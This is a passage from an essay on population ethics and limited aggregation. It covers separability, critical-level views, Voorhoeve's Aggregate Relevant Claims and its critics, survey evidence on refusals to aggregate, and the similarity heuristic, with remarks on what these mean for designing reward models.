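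Existence independence closes this gap. Together with impartiality, continuity and some other standard conditions, it leads to what Blackorby and colleagues call critical-level generalized utilitarianism, which scores an outcome by adding up g(u) − g(α) across people, where u is each person's welfare. The critical level α is the welfare at which an extra life makes the outcome neither better nor worse. In the example of the disabled child, if g is linear, x is better when α is above 1 and y is better when α is below 1.

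Most of the controversy over existence independence concerns α. Setting α to zero leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. A positive α avoids this, but it implies that some large populations of people with lives worth living are worse than smaller populations of people with lives not worth living. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) treats the choice between keeping and giving up independence as unsettled.

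This controversy hardly matters for judgements about whom to treat. When both options contain the same number of people, the critical level lowers both scores by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking. A person could reject existence independence for policies that affect births and still hold that a newcomer at the clinic should not change the choice between Ana and Ben.

| View | Separable when the same people exist either way? | Separable when the choice affects who exists? |
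|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarianism, as a sum | Yes | Yes |
| Average utilitarianism | Yes | No |
| Rank-weighted and similar egalitarian views | No | No |

### The argument from the long dead

If average utilitarianism were true, a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived. The child would raise the average of all the lives ever lived if those lives had gone badly, and might lower it if they had gone well. The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit's use of the Egyptians made it famous. It extends to a general argument for an additive ranking:

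1. The welfare of the ancient Egyptians has no bearing on our choices.
2. It has no bearing because our choices do not affect them, and not because they are dead or far away.
3. So the welfare of anyone whom a choice does not affect has no bearing on it.
4. The correct ranking of outcomes is complete, transitive and continuous, and more than two people matter.
5. So the correct ranking is additive.

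Few people would deny the first premise. Blackorby and colleagues add the example of a group that leaves Earth, settles a distant planet and loses all contact. It seems odd for the settlers' decisions about their own society to depend on how people on Earth are doing or how many there are, since the settlers could not find out either of these things.

A premise about the dead alone can have surprisingly strong implications. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, used an axiom called independence of the utilities of the dead to single out the critical-level views. In their framework, social value depends on people's lifetime welfare and does not discount later lives, so the ranking gives no reason to treat an unaffected living person differently from a dead one with the same lifetime welfare.

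Egalitarians can accept the first premise and reject the second. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) describes a relational egalitarian who objects to inequality only between people with a morally significant relationship, such as trading partners or members of the same political community. On this view, the Egyptians are irrelevant because we have no such relationship with them. Tarsney and colleagues defend the objection about Egyptians but concede that it does not commit anyone to full separability.

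The rank-weighted example shows how a relationship could matter. Weighting three people's levels by 3, 2 and 1 gives the same score as doubling their total welfare and subtracting half the sum of the gaps between them. Moving from x to y raises the sum of the gaps from 28 to 36 when Carl is at 20, and from 12 to 26 when he is at 0. The increase is smaller when Carl is at 20 because Ben's rise from 6 to 13 brings him closer to Carl, but takes him further away when Carl is at 0. Plan y therefore adds more inequality when Carl is poor, even though it doesn't change his welfare.

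If Carl was an ancient Egyptian, a relational egalitarian would count only the gap between Ana and Ben. Plan y then wins by half a point, whether Carl was at 20 or at 0. So this view can explain why Carl's level matters if he is a fellow patient but not if he lived in ancient Egypt.

The relational view needs a rule for which relationships count, and these relationships do not sort people into separate groups. You may have a significant relationship with your grandmother, and she with hers, and so on back to ancient Egypt, without your having one with any ancient Egyptian. Treating groups as separate also causes problems. The philosopher Kalle Grill has proposed averaging welfare within each generation and adding up the averages, so that the welfare of ancient Egyptians does not affect today's choices. Tarsney and colleagues reply with a case where one generation has two people, at welfare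 levels 21 and 31, and the next has one, at 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. Now make everyone worse off by 1 and delay the birth of the person who was at 21, so that they belong to the later generation. The averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. Grill's view therefore counts a change that harms everyone as an improvement. A view that counts gaps between pairs of people avoids this problem, as long as it never gives the gaps so much weight that a gain for everyone makes things worse.

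### The argument from risk

Broome's case for adding up people's good belongs to a tradition that the economist John Harsanyi began in the 1950s. It starts from premises about uncertain prospects and never mentions bystanders:

1. If one prospect has a better outcome than another however the uncertainty turns out, it is better.
2. If two prospects are equally good for each person, they are equally good overall.

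Suppose a fair coin decides both how well off Carl will be and which plan the clinic adopts. The figures in brackets are the rank-weighted scores.

| | Heads: Carl at 20 | Tails: Carl at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect P | Plan x (50) | Plan y (17) |
| Prospect Q | Plan y (52) | Plan x (18) |

Q has the higher score whichever way the coin lands, so by the first premise Q is better. But under both prospects, Ana has an even chance of 6 or 2, Ben has an even chance of 6 or 13, and Carl gets 20 on heads and 0 on tails. The prospects are equally good for each person, so by the second premise the prospects are equally good overall. The rank-weighted view therefore cannot satisfy both premises, and the same construction works against any bystander reversal of this form.

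Giving up continuity is not enough to avoid adding up value person by person. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) shows that, for a finite population, a version of Harsanyi's theorem still produces a sum of individual utilities without assuming continuity, completeness or comparisons between people. The theorem relies instead on strong assumptions about how to rank risky prospects.

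An egalitarian is likely to reject the second premise. Ben's chances are the same under both prospects, but under Q he does well when Carl does well, so the gap between them is 7 or 6, compared with 14 or 13 under P. Ana is further from Carl under Q, but all the gaps over the two coin results add up to 48, compared with 54 under P. Looking at each person's chances separately leaves out these gaps, just as looking at each person's welfare separately does. The argument won't persuade someone who already thinks that inequality between people matters in itself, but it does show that this person must sometimes prefer a prospect that is better for nobody than the alternative.

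In *Weighing Goods*, Broome offers egalitarians a way to keep both premises. He treats unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, so it is part of that person's welfare. If Ana is worse off for having less than Carl, a complete measure of her welfare will change when his does. People's welfare can still be added up, but a developer could not calculate Ana's term from her own health or income alone. An additive reward with one term per person would work only if its inputs already reflected these comparisons.

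This makes surveys about income hard to interpret. Among the 620 students whose answers Schokkaert and Tarroux discuss, only about 55% agreed that raising one person's income, with nobody else's falling, makes society better off. Students mostly rejected this when the person was already well off. Schokkaert and Tarroux suggest that they may have thought the poor feel worse when they fall further behind. If so, the students believed the raise affected the welfare of the poor too, and their answers are compatible with separability of welfare. The switches by Amiel and Cowell's students are ambiguous in the same way, so neither set of answers shows that people reject separability once all the effects on welfare are considered.

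### Bystanders in large populations

The disagreement matters less in practice when many people are unaffected by the choice. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove that when this background population is large enough, many non-additive views rank outcomes almost as some additive view does. Average utilitarianism approaches a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average welfare, and several egalitarian views approach prioritarianism.

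The rank-weighted view helps show why. Suppose Ana and Ben live among a thousand bystanders whose levels are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and the weights now run from 1,002 for the worst-off person to 1 for the best-off. A person's weight then depends almost entirely on how many bystanders are above them, and therefore on their own level. Plan y beats plan x by about 475 points. One newcomer can reduce this lead by at most 4, so it would take about 120 newcomers, all at level 6, to reverse the ranking.

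But the resulting additive view depends on the background population. If the thousand bystanders are spread evenly from 0 to 13 instead, far fewer of them are above Ben as he rises, so his gain carries less weight and plan x wins by about 885 points. An additive reward that matched an egalitarian's judgements in the first population would therefore choose the plan that the egalitarian judges worse in the second.

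## Limited aggregation: the case that some reversals express values

Most of Voorhoeve's respondents would let enough cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, but would not let any number of headaches do so. A developer who insists on an additive reward must treat one of these answers as a mistake, but defenders of limited aggregation think neither is.

### How Aggregate Relevant Claims works

The best-known version comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* It is a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims, or ARC, and it has five parts:

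1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim, which is a moral call to be helped.
2. Two claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. The right choice is the one that satisfies the greatest total strength of relevant claims.

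Suppose that a claim to escape death has a strength of 100, a claim to escape a severe harm 10.05, and a claim to escape a mild harm 1. Suppose that a claim is relevant if it is at least 5% as strong as the strongest claim it competes with. A severe harm is then relevant to a death, at about 10%, and ten severe harms outweigh one death by 100.5 to 100. A mild harm is only 1% as strong as a death, so even a billion mild harms add no weight against it.

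Bystanders have no claim under the first part, so Carl's arrival at the clinic would not affect the choice between Ana and Ben. It may affect the choice under a later version, in Voorhoeve's *Balancing small against large burdens* (2018), because there a claim is stronger the worse off its holder is compared with other people, who could include Carl.

### Why headaches drop out

Voorhoeve starts from two ways of treating people as equals, both described by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. On the first, helping two people with equal claims matters twice as much as helping one, so claims add up. On the second, each person's life is separate, so we should only compare claims one person at a time, and the strongest claim always wins. Voorhoeve thinks both have some authority over us. ARC adds claims up, but only as long as the result does not depart too far from that of the one-to-one comparisons.

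Voorhoeve decides how much weaker a claim can be and still be relevant by looking at what people may put first in their own lives. Suppose you will become paraplegic unless you spend your savings on treatment, and the same money would save a stranger's life. Voorhoeve thinks you may pay for your treatment, though saving the stranger would be admirable. But you could not decently let the stranger die to spare yourself a headache. On this proposal, a claim is relevant exactly when its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

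The test relies on Adam Smith's idea of sympathy, in which we imagine ourselves in another person's position with the attitudes a decent person would have there. We can do this for any one headache sufferer, or for each of them in turn, but not for a million at once. In the headache case, if we allow each person as much self-concern as morality permits, we conclude from every position that the dying person comes first. In the paraplegia case, we reach different answers from different positions, and only then does the decision depend on how many people are on each side. Voorhoeve compares this to a unanimity rule with a weighted majority vote as a fallback.

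The philosopher John Halstead objected in 2016 that ARC is ad hoc, because there are endless ways to combine adding up claims with comparing them one to one, and Voorhoeve seems to have picked the one that gives the verdicts he wanted. Voorhoeve answers that moral theory partly works this way. We look for principles that explain our confident judgements and also fit with deeper ideals, and each gives the others some support.

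Halstead's other, more serious objection is that we fail to sympathise with the headache sufferers only because we compare them with the dying person one at a time, which a utilitarian sees no reason to do. Voorhoeve accepts that the argument assumes some merit in one-to-one comparison and does not try to prove it. So ARC offers no help to a reader who thinks that only totals matter. But a reader who finds both totals and one-to-one comparison compelling can use it to draw a principled line between cases, and that is enough to make the switch for paraplegia and the refusal for headaches look like a single coherent outlook.

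### Options that nobody takes

ARC also produces cycles like the one in the choices of Kowalczyk's captain. Under ARC, with the figures above, a health manager should prevent ten severe harms rather than one death (100.5 to 100), and 200 mild harms rather than ten severe ones (200 to 100.5). But the manager should prevent one death rather than 200 mild harms, because mild claims are not relevant when compared with a death.

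Voorhoeve denies that this breaks transitivity, for a reason he takes from Broome. Preventing 200 mild harms disrespects the person who dies if the alternative was saving a life, but it disrespects nobody if the alternative was preventing ten severe harms. If preventing the mild harms is a different option in each case, the manager has not ranked the same three options in a circle.

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, points out that utilitarians need this move too, which suggests it isn't just a trick. Suppose you must give an award to one of two candidates, drawn from A, B and C. Leaving the candidates' feelings aside, A would be the best choice, then B, then C, but C would be utterly miserable about losing to A in particular. A utilitarian should then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. Nobody takes this to refute utilitarianism, because "A wins and C is miserable" is a different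 outcome from "A wins against B".

The cases still differ because the disrespect in Voorhoeve's case depends on what else the manager could have done, while C's misery is part of the outcome and would appear in a full description of it. A reward model could therefore reproduce the manager's choices only if its input included the rejected option. The reply also suits a theory of right choices better than a theory of good outcomes. The philosopher Larry Temkin holds a view like ARC about which outcomes are better, and is willing to consider that "better than" is not transitive, which Tomlin calls a significant bullet to bite.

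If all three options are open, the manager should prevent the ten severe harms. Because the dying person could be saved, the mild claims are irrelevant, and the ten severe harms narrowly outweigh the death. If the dying person cannot be saved, the manager should prevent the 200 mild harms instead. Halstead and earlier critics found this baffling. The manager would have to find out whether the dying person can be saved, despite not saving that person either way. It also seems an odd form of respect to let someone die but change who else gets help because of them.

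Voorhoeve replies with an example. You could offer your spare room to an asylum seeker, which would be generous but is not your duty, and you prefer to live alone. Then an old friend asks to stay for a few months, and you once promised to return exactly this favour. You may not refuse merely to protect your privacy, but you may refuse in order to house the asylum seeker. If you have to share your home anyway, you would prefer to do the greater good. The friend's request therefore leads you to take in the asylum seeker, even though you turn the friend down. It would even make sense to check your inbox to see whether the friend had really asked.

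The story shows that a sensible person can let an option they reject change their choice between two others, but not that a dying person's claim works like a promise. Still, Tomlin, who ends up rejecting ARC, finds the replies on this point convincing. So the case for respecting this pattern is reasonably good, at least for people who share the thought about disrespect.

### When people join both sides

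In all these examples, everyone on the same side has the same claim. Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have different claims, and the strength figures are enough to work through it.

| | The death side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | One death: 100 | Ten severe harms: 100.5 |
| Joining at stage 2 | One mild harm | A billion mild harms |
| Relevant strength at stage 2 | 101 | 100.5 |

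At stage 1 the ten people with severe harms win. At stage 2 one person with a mild harm joins the death side, and a billion people with the same mild harm join the other side. The strongest claim competing with the one person's is a severe harm. The mild harm, at 1, is about 10% of the severe harm's 10.05, so it is relevant and adds a point. The billion claims add nothing because they compete with a death. The death side now wins, although far more people joined the side that was winning. This is a two-sided reversal, because the newcomers' claims, judged alone, favour the billion.

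Tomlin objects that equal claims should have equal weight, and here one mild claim counts while a billion others do not. Respect doesn't justify the reversal either, because letting one person die to help the ten was not disrespectful at stage 1, and it is hard to see how also helping a billion more people could make it so. The lone newcomer has no grounds for complaint, because ten people with stronger claims and a larger group with the same claim are on the other side. The reversal comes from the wording of the fourth part of ARC, and the values behind ARC do not support it. A developer could therefore have good reason to respect people's refusal to trade a life for headaches without having any reason to reproduce this reversal.

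The obvious repair is to measure every claim against the strongest claim on either side. All the mild claims then drop out at stage 2, and the ten win as before. But in Tomlin's second example, adapted to the present figures, a lifeboat crew is heading for 200 people who face a mild harm, rather than ten who face a severe one. The crew then learns that the 200 are with one more person, who will die without help. The mild claims are now too weak to count, the ten win by 100.5 to 100, and the crew must turn the boat round. Learning that someone in the group is dying has led the crew to abandon the group, which violates monotonicity in the same way as the 1110 answers from Osnabrück.

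Tomlin also tried two hybrid rules, and each had a similar fault. Under one, a dying person's claim defeats any number of mild harms, but it can lose once someone with a mild harm joins the dying person's side, because that makes every mild claim relevant. Tomlin suspects that no rule of this kind can both give equal claims equal weight and ensure that a new claim never hurts its own side.

Some defenders keep the original wording. Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, credit the philosophers Kirsten Mann and Victor Tadros with arguing that, to count, a claim must be strong enough relative to the strongest claim it competes with. Defenders of this reading can reply that relevance was always a relation between competing claims, so two equal claims may differ in weight if they face different opponents. That explains why the claims of the billion stop counting, but it does less to explain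 why the one newcomer should decide whether ten people escape a severe harm.

### Matching claims in stages

Tadros developed another answer, called local relevance, which Aart van Gils and Tomlin refined in 2020. It compares the two sides in stages, starting with the strongest claims. Claims on the other side that are relevant to these can cancel them out. The strongest remaining claims then set the standard of relevance for the next stage, and so on until only one side has claims left.

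In the two-stage case, the ten severe harms match the death, which leaves one mild harm against a billion, so there is no reversal. In the lifeboat case, the ten severe harms again match the death, which leaves 200 mild harms with nothing to weigh against them, and the crew keeps going.

In a thesis on matching, van Gils discusses two problems with the method: it is unclear how to match the claims and what to do with partial leftovers. The choice of how to match the claims can change the verdict. Suppose one side has a death and 1,000 trivial harms with a strength of 0.3 each, and the other has ten severe harms and twenty moderate ones with a strength of 5 each.

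- If the ten severe harms match the death, twenty moderate harms remain. A trivial harm is 6% as strong as a moderate one, so the trivial harms count, and the death side wins by 300 to 100.
- If the twenty moderate harms match the death, ten severe harms remain. A trivial harm is only 3% as strong as a severe one, so the trivial harms drop out and the other side wins.

Local relevance also does not eliminate two-sided reversals. A manager who uses it saves one person from death rather than 1,000 people from a mild harm. The same manager prevents 150 mild harms rather than ten severe ones (150 to 100.5). When the two choices are combined, the death and the 150 mild harms are on one side, and the 1,000 mild harms and ten severe harms are on the other. The ten severe harms match the death and the 1,000 mild harms outweigh the 150, so the manager now helps the two groups that lost when the choices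 were separate.

This is the second of the two awkward results in Joe Horton's 2018 dilemma, and the two-stage case is an example of the first. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* argues that limited aggregation can avoid the first result, which would be devastating, but has to accept the second, which is not.

Anyone whose choices form a cycle must stop favouring the side that won each choice separately at some point when the choices are combined. Suppose someone would prevent one death rather than 1,000 mild harms, 150 mild harms rather than ten severe ones, and ten severe harms rather than one death. Together, the winning sides contain one death, ten severe harms and 150 mild harms, and the losing sides contain one death, ten severe harms and 1,000 mild harms. The first group is the same as the second but with 850 fewer people facing mild harms, so nobody could sensibly prefer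 to help it. Better rules for matching can change the point at which the person has to switch, but they can't remove the need to do so.

Horton later argued that limited aggregation also goes wrong over a series of decisions. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) replies that we should reject the principles linking one decision to the next.

### A fixed threshold, and budgets

People can keep the two original judgements without accepting cycles or two-sided reversals. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe a different family of views that set a fixed welfare threshold. Any gain below the threshold takes priority over any number of gains above it, while the claims of people below it add up. If death and paraplegia both leave people below the threshold and a headache does not, enough paraplegias outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

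This amounts to adding up value person by person into two separate totals and using the second only to break ties in the first. Two groups that each win separately therefore also win when combined. The drawback is that the tiniest gain to one person just below the threshold outweighs an enormous gain to millions of people just above it.

The distinction matters when inferring a training target from survey answers. A person who switches for paraplegia but refuses for headaches might hold either view, and only the relative view commits them to cycles.

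Dutch health policy follows a similar pattern. According to Luptakova and Voorhoeve, the institute that advises on the country's insurance package accepts higher prices for treating heavier burdens, up to €80,000 per quality-adjusted life year. But it holds that a burden of less than a tenth of a quality-adjusted life year per year gives a patient no claim to money that could save lives.

Tomlin doubts that ARC itself can guide such policies, because claims on a health budget rarely compete in the way ARC requires. Suppose a hospital has $1 million. Two dying patients need operations at $500,000 each, and a billion people need headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The hospital can afford to treat any two of these people, so no two individual claims compete, and ARC gives no guidance.

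The alternative of comparing every claim on the budget with the strongest one can exclude mild claims because of a patient who will be saved anyway. Suppose the hospital can save a dying patient very cheaply, and must divide the rest of its money between a few severe cases that are expensive to treat and a great many mild ones that are cheap to treat. The dying patient's claim excludes the mild ones, so the hospital spends the rest on the severe cases, even though the mild claims would have outweighed the severe ones if only those two groups had been compared. An allocation system that works with budgets, as most would, needs a rule for such cases, and ARC does not contain one.

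### How many people judge this way

Voorhoeve reanalysed several older surveys to see how many people accept the pair of judgements behind limited aggregation. In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 students how many people would have to be cured of a lesser illness to equal the benefit of saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. The lesser illnesses included a small cyst on the hand that occasionally hurts and a benign growth in the lining of the brain that causes frequent, often debilitating headaches. By Voorhoeve's calculation, about 36% gave a number for the growth but said that no number of people cured of the cyst would be enough.

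The sample was tiny, and the question was about total benefit rather than what it would be right to do. Someone can think that curing a billion cysts would produce more total benefit than saving ten lives and still think it wrong to let the ten people die.

A 2007 survey by Laura Damschroder and colleagues asked 827 participants, chosen to represent the US population, to choose between curing ten people of quadriplegia and curing up to a million of a lesser paralysis. The share who always chose the ten was 40% when the lesser paralysis was in one foot and 7% when it was paraplegia. Of these refusals to switch to the larger group, 59% held for any number of people in the world. Voorhoeve applies that 59% to both groups, which gives 23.6% and 4.1%, and takes the difference of 19.5% as the share who accept limited aggregation. The 59% may not apply equally to both groups. The 19.5% is probably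 too low in any case, since losing the use of a foot is not a minor harm.

The third survey, by Frank Cowell and colleagues in 2015, was about money. A third of the 642 British and Norwegian students rejected leximin but would still take £1 from every rich person, however many there were, to give one poor person a large enough gain. Some may have thought that losing £1 does a rich person no harm, which would inflate the figure. Others may have objected to taking people's money, which would lower it.

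Luptakova and Voorhoeve designed their British survey to avoid such faults. Between 25% and 33% of respondents gave answers that fit limited aggregation, depending on how one classifies people who gave death and paraplegia equal priority and rated them as almost equally severe. Only 10% to 12% fit full aggregation, and 12% fit leximin. The remaining 44% fit none of these, mostly because they gave equal priority to equally large groups whose conditions they rated as very different in severity.

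Kneer and Viehoff reused Ubel's illnesses but asked a better question. They asked people in the United States how many patients with the less serious condition there would have to be before a hospital manager should choose to cure them instead of ten patients with the worse one. They recruited 127 people and analysed the answers of the 77 who passed attention and comprehension checks. The table gives the percentage who said that no number would be enough.

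| Worse condition | Against the brain growth | Against a damaged knee | Against a cyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal appendicitis | 68 | 82 | 94 |
| Brain growth | | 56 | 82 |
| Damaged knee | | | 86 |

Of the participants, 58% gave a number in some comparisons and refused in others, which Kneer and Viehoff count as limited aggregation. This count is generous because it includes any mix of numbers and refusals, whatever the pattern. Another 39% refused every time, and only 3% of this small sample never refused, which means they aggregated without limit. The refusals did not correlate with questionnaire measures of how much people rely on intuition or enjoy thinking hard, which is mild evidence against attributing them to careless thought.

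In this study, 68% refused to trade lives for the brain growth and 94% for the cyst, compared with 5% and 40% in Ubel's study. The samples differed, but so did the wording, and Damschroder's group also found many more refusals when people had to say what to choose than when they had to compare benefits. A developer may therefore collect mostly aggregative answers by asking annotators which outcome does more good, and mostly refusals by asking what the system should do.

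One rival explanation for people's refusal is that they have poor intuitions about large numbers. Voorhoeve proposed two ways to test ARC against this explanation.

The first is to check whether people refuse to add up a harm across victims exactly when they think a person must accept that harm to save a stranger's life. Kneer and Viehoff ran a version of this test with 138 people. Participants first decided whether a hospital near a sawmill should save one patient with a fatal head injury or a very large number of severed fingers, and 66% said no number of fingers would justify letting the patient die. Participants then imagined a stranger trapped in a burning building and chose the worst injury they would be morally required to accept to save the stranger's life.

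If Voorhoeve is right about the rationale, those who refused to add up fingers should think themselves obliged to give up a finger. Yet 41% of them set the limit of their obligation below that, compared with 60% of those who did add up fingers. The difference was in the predicted direction, but the overall correlation was weak (0.16) and not statistically significant. Kneer and Viehoff note that this cannot refute Voorhoeve, whose theory concerns which self-concern is permissible, not what people believe about it. It does count against the idea that most people who refuse are applying Voorhoeve's rationale. They may be expressing some other value, or they may have no further reason. The latter is roughly the view of Tadros, who thinks it is a basic moral fact that strong claims cancel very weak ones.

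Another of Kneer and Viehoff's experiments bears on local relevance. Two women will die of snake bites, and Sally has only one dose of antidote. If she saves one of them, Ms Jones, she can also give an aspirin to Ms Jones's husband, who has a mild headache. Under local relevance, the two deaths cancel out, so the headache breaks the tie and Sally should save Ms Jones. But 55% of participants who read this version wanted her to flip a coin to decide whom to save. When the husband instead had a lifelong condition that caused a mild headache about once a week, only 22% chose the coin and 67% chose to save Ms Jones.

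The first result is hard to reconcile with local relevance. The second is hard to reconcile with a simple division into relevant and irrelevant claims, because a weekly mild headache is still far less serious than death. Perhaps a harm can be serious enough to break a tie between two lives even though no number of such harms would add up to a life. This is a guess, since the study had 109 participants and only two versions of the story.

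Voorhoeve's second test is whether a person's choices form a cycle. Applying ARC can lead to a cycle, as it did for the health manager, but becoming less sensitive to added numbers as the total grows cannot, because each option then has a fixed value whatever the alternative.

These surveys show support for the judgements from which ARC starts, but they don't show anyone making the two-sided reversals that follow from it. None of them tested for a cycle with fixed numbers of people, and none added people to both sides of a choice. Kneer and Viehoff's table does show that at most 32% of participants could have made judgements that cycle from appendicitis to the brain growth to the damaged knee and back. That cycle requires accepting some number of brain growths in place of ten deaths, and only 32% did.

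## Mental shortcuts: the case that some reversals are errors

In *Similarity and the trustworthiness of distributive judgements*, Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace (2019) report an experiment in which 32 of their 79 participants made cyclical choices about whom to help. They attributed most of these cycles to a mental shortcut. Voorhoeve also devised Aggregate Relevant Claims, which permits some cycles, so he does not regard every cycle as a mistake.

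### An experiment with mild health problems

The researchers recruited 82 people through University College London, nearly three-quarters of them students, and asked them which of two groups the National Health Service should treat. All the patients were in their mid-thirties and had recently been in perfect health. Without treatment they would live a normal lifespan at reduced well-being, and with treatment they would return to full health. Well-being ran from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). In a tutorial, the researchers told participants that a gain of a given size benefits a person equally at any point on this scale.

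Each participant faced 16 pairs of options three times, in random order, which makes 48 choices. Voorhoeve and colleagues counted someone as favouring an option if they chose it at least twice out of three times. They dropped three people who had repeatedly chosen to treat 14 patients rather than 31 sicker ones, which left 79. Ten of the pairs came from these five options:

| Option | Well-being before treatment | Gain for each | People treated | Total gain |
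|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

The patients are sicker and the total gain is larger further down the table, so utilitarians, prioritarians, egalitarians and followers of leximin all agree that the lower option in every pair is better.

The researchers suspected that many people would use a shortcut called the similarity heuristic, which psychologists had mostly studied in choices between gambles. It has three steps:

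1. If one option is at least as good in both respects (here, the number of people and the gain for each) and better in one, choose it.
2. Otherwise, check whether the options look alike in just one respect. If they do, ignore that respect and choose the option that is better in the other.
3. If neither step gives an answer, decide in some other way.

Between A and B, the gains of 0.05 and 0.09 both look small, but 48 people look like a lot more than 27, so someone using the heuristic picks A. Between A and E, the gains look different as well as the numbers of people, so a person has to decide another way, and the researchers expected most people to favour the sicker group. Someone who chooses like this may pick A over B and B over C, but C over A.

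One participant explained choosing A by noting that it helped 21 more people and "there was only 0.04 difference in severity of problem." But measured as ratios, the options differ about as much in severity (0.09 is 1.8 times 0.05) as in the number of people helped (48 is 1.78 times 27).

### What people chose

A majority favoured the healthier group in three of the four neighbouring pairs: 58% chose A over B, 54% chose B over C and 52% chose C over D. Only 38% chose D over E, perhaps because 15 and 12 people also look alike. Support for the healthier group fell as the options got further apart: 42% chose A over C, 32% chose A over D and 23% chose A over E.

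If the participants had voted on each pair, A would have beaten B, B would have beaten C, and C would have beaten A. A vote can produce a cycle even when every voter is consistent, so the individual choices are better evidence. Of the 79 people, 47 never chose in a cycle, 28 (35.4%) chose in a cycle that the heuristic predicts, and 4 (5.1%) chose in one that it does not. Voorhoeve and colleagues argue that random slips would have produced both kinds of cycle equally often.

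Guesswork is a more serious rival explanation. People may have guessed between neighbouring options, whose totals are very close, but reliably helped the sicker group when the options were further apart. That would also produce cycles mainly in the predicted direction. But participants' written explanations are evidence against guessing. When comparing A with B, 40.5% of participants cited the similar gains and 30.4% cited the sicker group's needs. When comparing A with E, 2.5% cited similarity and 63.3% cited the sicker group's needs.

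The researchers also matched each person with the rule that best described their choices. The similarity heuristic was the best match for 41.8% of people, followed by always helping the worse off (35.4%), always helping the greater number (12.7%) and maximising total well-being (5.1%). The rest were tied between two rules. The heuristic had an advantage because the researchers allowed for two views of which options look alike. When they applied a single view to everyone, its share fell to 36.7%. Even with both views allowed, the heuristic failed to predict about a fifth of the choices made by the people matched with it.

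### From a shortcut to a mistake

The same participants faced other pairs in which the groups plainly differed in both respects. In one, they could treat ten people at 0.05, for a total gain of 9.5, or fifty people at 0.80, for a total gain of 10. About 86% chose the ten, giving up some total well-being to help people who were much worse off. Choosing A over B means giving up total well-being to help people who are better off. Yet 49.4% of participants chose both A and the ten very sick people, and only 5.1% chose both B and the fifty.

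Voorhoeve and colleagues conclude that the choices the heuristic produces are unreliable evidence of what people value. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Its general form is:

1. The judgement comes from a certain process.
2. That process ignores something that matters, or responds to something that doesn't.
3. Nothing else supports the judgement.
4. So the judgement is a poor guide to whom we should help.

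The first premise is well supported here, because the choices and the explanations point to the same process. Several commentators suggested instead that participants wanted to maximise total well-being but miscalculated. That doesn't fit the choice between ten people and fifty, where the sums are easier and most participants still chose the smaller total.

The second premise is also plausible. The heuristic leaves out the difference in how much the patients stand to gain, which these participants cared about a great deal in other pairs.

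The third premise needs more care, because an unusual theory could allow choosing A over B, though no standard theory does. Suppose each complete cure adds 0.01 to an option's value, however much the patient gains, and gains to the very sick count one and a half times. A then scores 2.88 to B's 2.70, and helping the ten very sick people scores 14.35, against 10.5 for helping the fifty. Somebody might really value completing as many cures as possible, although only 10% of participants justified their choice between A and B by citing the greater number.

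However, no such scoring rule can produce a cycle. Aggregate Relevant Claims cannot produce this one either, because in every pair the sicker group's claims are individually stronger and larger in total. The 28 people with predicted cycles are therefore the strongest evidence of error in this experiment.

It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond the laboratory. The screen showed the number of patients in much larger type than the levels of well-being, and gave each group's starting and final levels but not the gain. Voorhoeve and colleagues reply that people gave well-being plenty of weight in other pairs with the same layout. They accept that a different layout could change which options look alike, and so which ones people choose. Anyone who collects such judgements as training data also has to choose a layout, and that choice could affect the judgements.

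The heuristic could also affect one-sided switches, though the experiment did not add people to an existing case. Suppose the choice is between curing the 27 people in B and curing a growing number of people at 0.95. At 30 against 27, both the numbers and the gains look alike, so a person may fall back on helping the sicker group. At 40 against 27, the numbers look different, and the person switches to the healthier group. Switching at some point is reasonable on both utilitarian and prioritarian views, but this person does it too early. A utilitarian would wait until the healthier group had 49 people, and a prioritarian would wait longer.

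Voorhoeve and colleagues also use the heuristic to explain a survey of senior Canadian health professionals, most of whom would rather give 500 cancer patients twenty more years each than give 10,000 patients one more year each. Both options add 10,000 years in total. If people compare each patient's life with and without treatment, the difference looks small for the 10,000 and large for the 500, so the heuristic favours the 500. But if people compare the size of the groups and the size of the gains, the options differ in both respects, and the heuristic favours neither option. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which means that the first premise rests here on a guess about how people picture the case.

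A critic could use the same guess to debunk people's refusal to let any number of headaches outweigh a death, since a life with one extra headache looks much like a life without it. But Voorhoeve defends that refusal elsewhere as a form of respect for the dying person, so the critic would also have to rebut his defence to establish the third premise.

### Losing the feel for large numbers

Another explanation of the refusal is that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, compares our response to lost lives with our perception of light and sound. In some studies of brightness, a light has to be four times as intense to look twice as bright. Slovic thinks concern for victims grows in a similar way, so we would hardly feel a difference between saving 87 lives and 88. Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *The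 More Who Die, the Less We Care*, argue that this insensitivity sometimes makes our responses to mass tragedies irrational.

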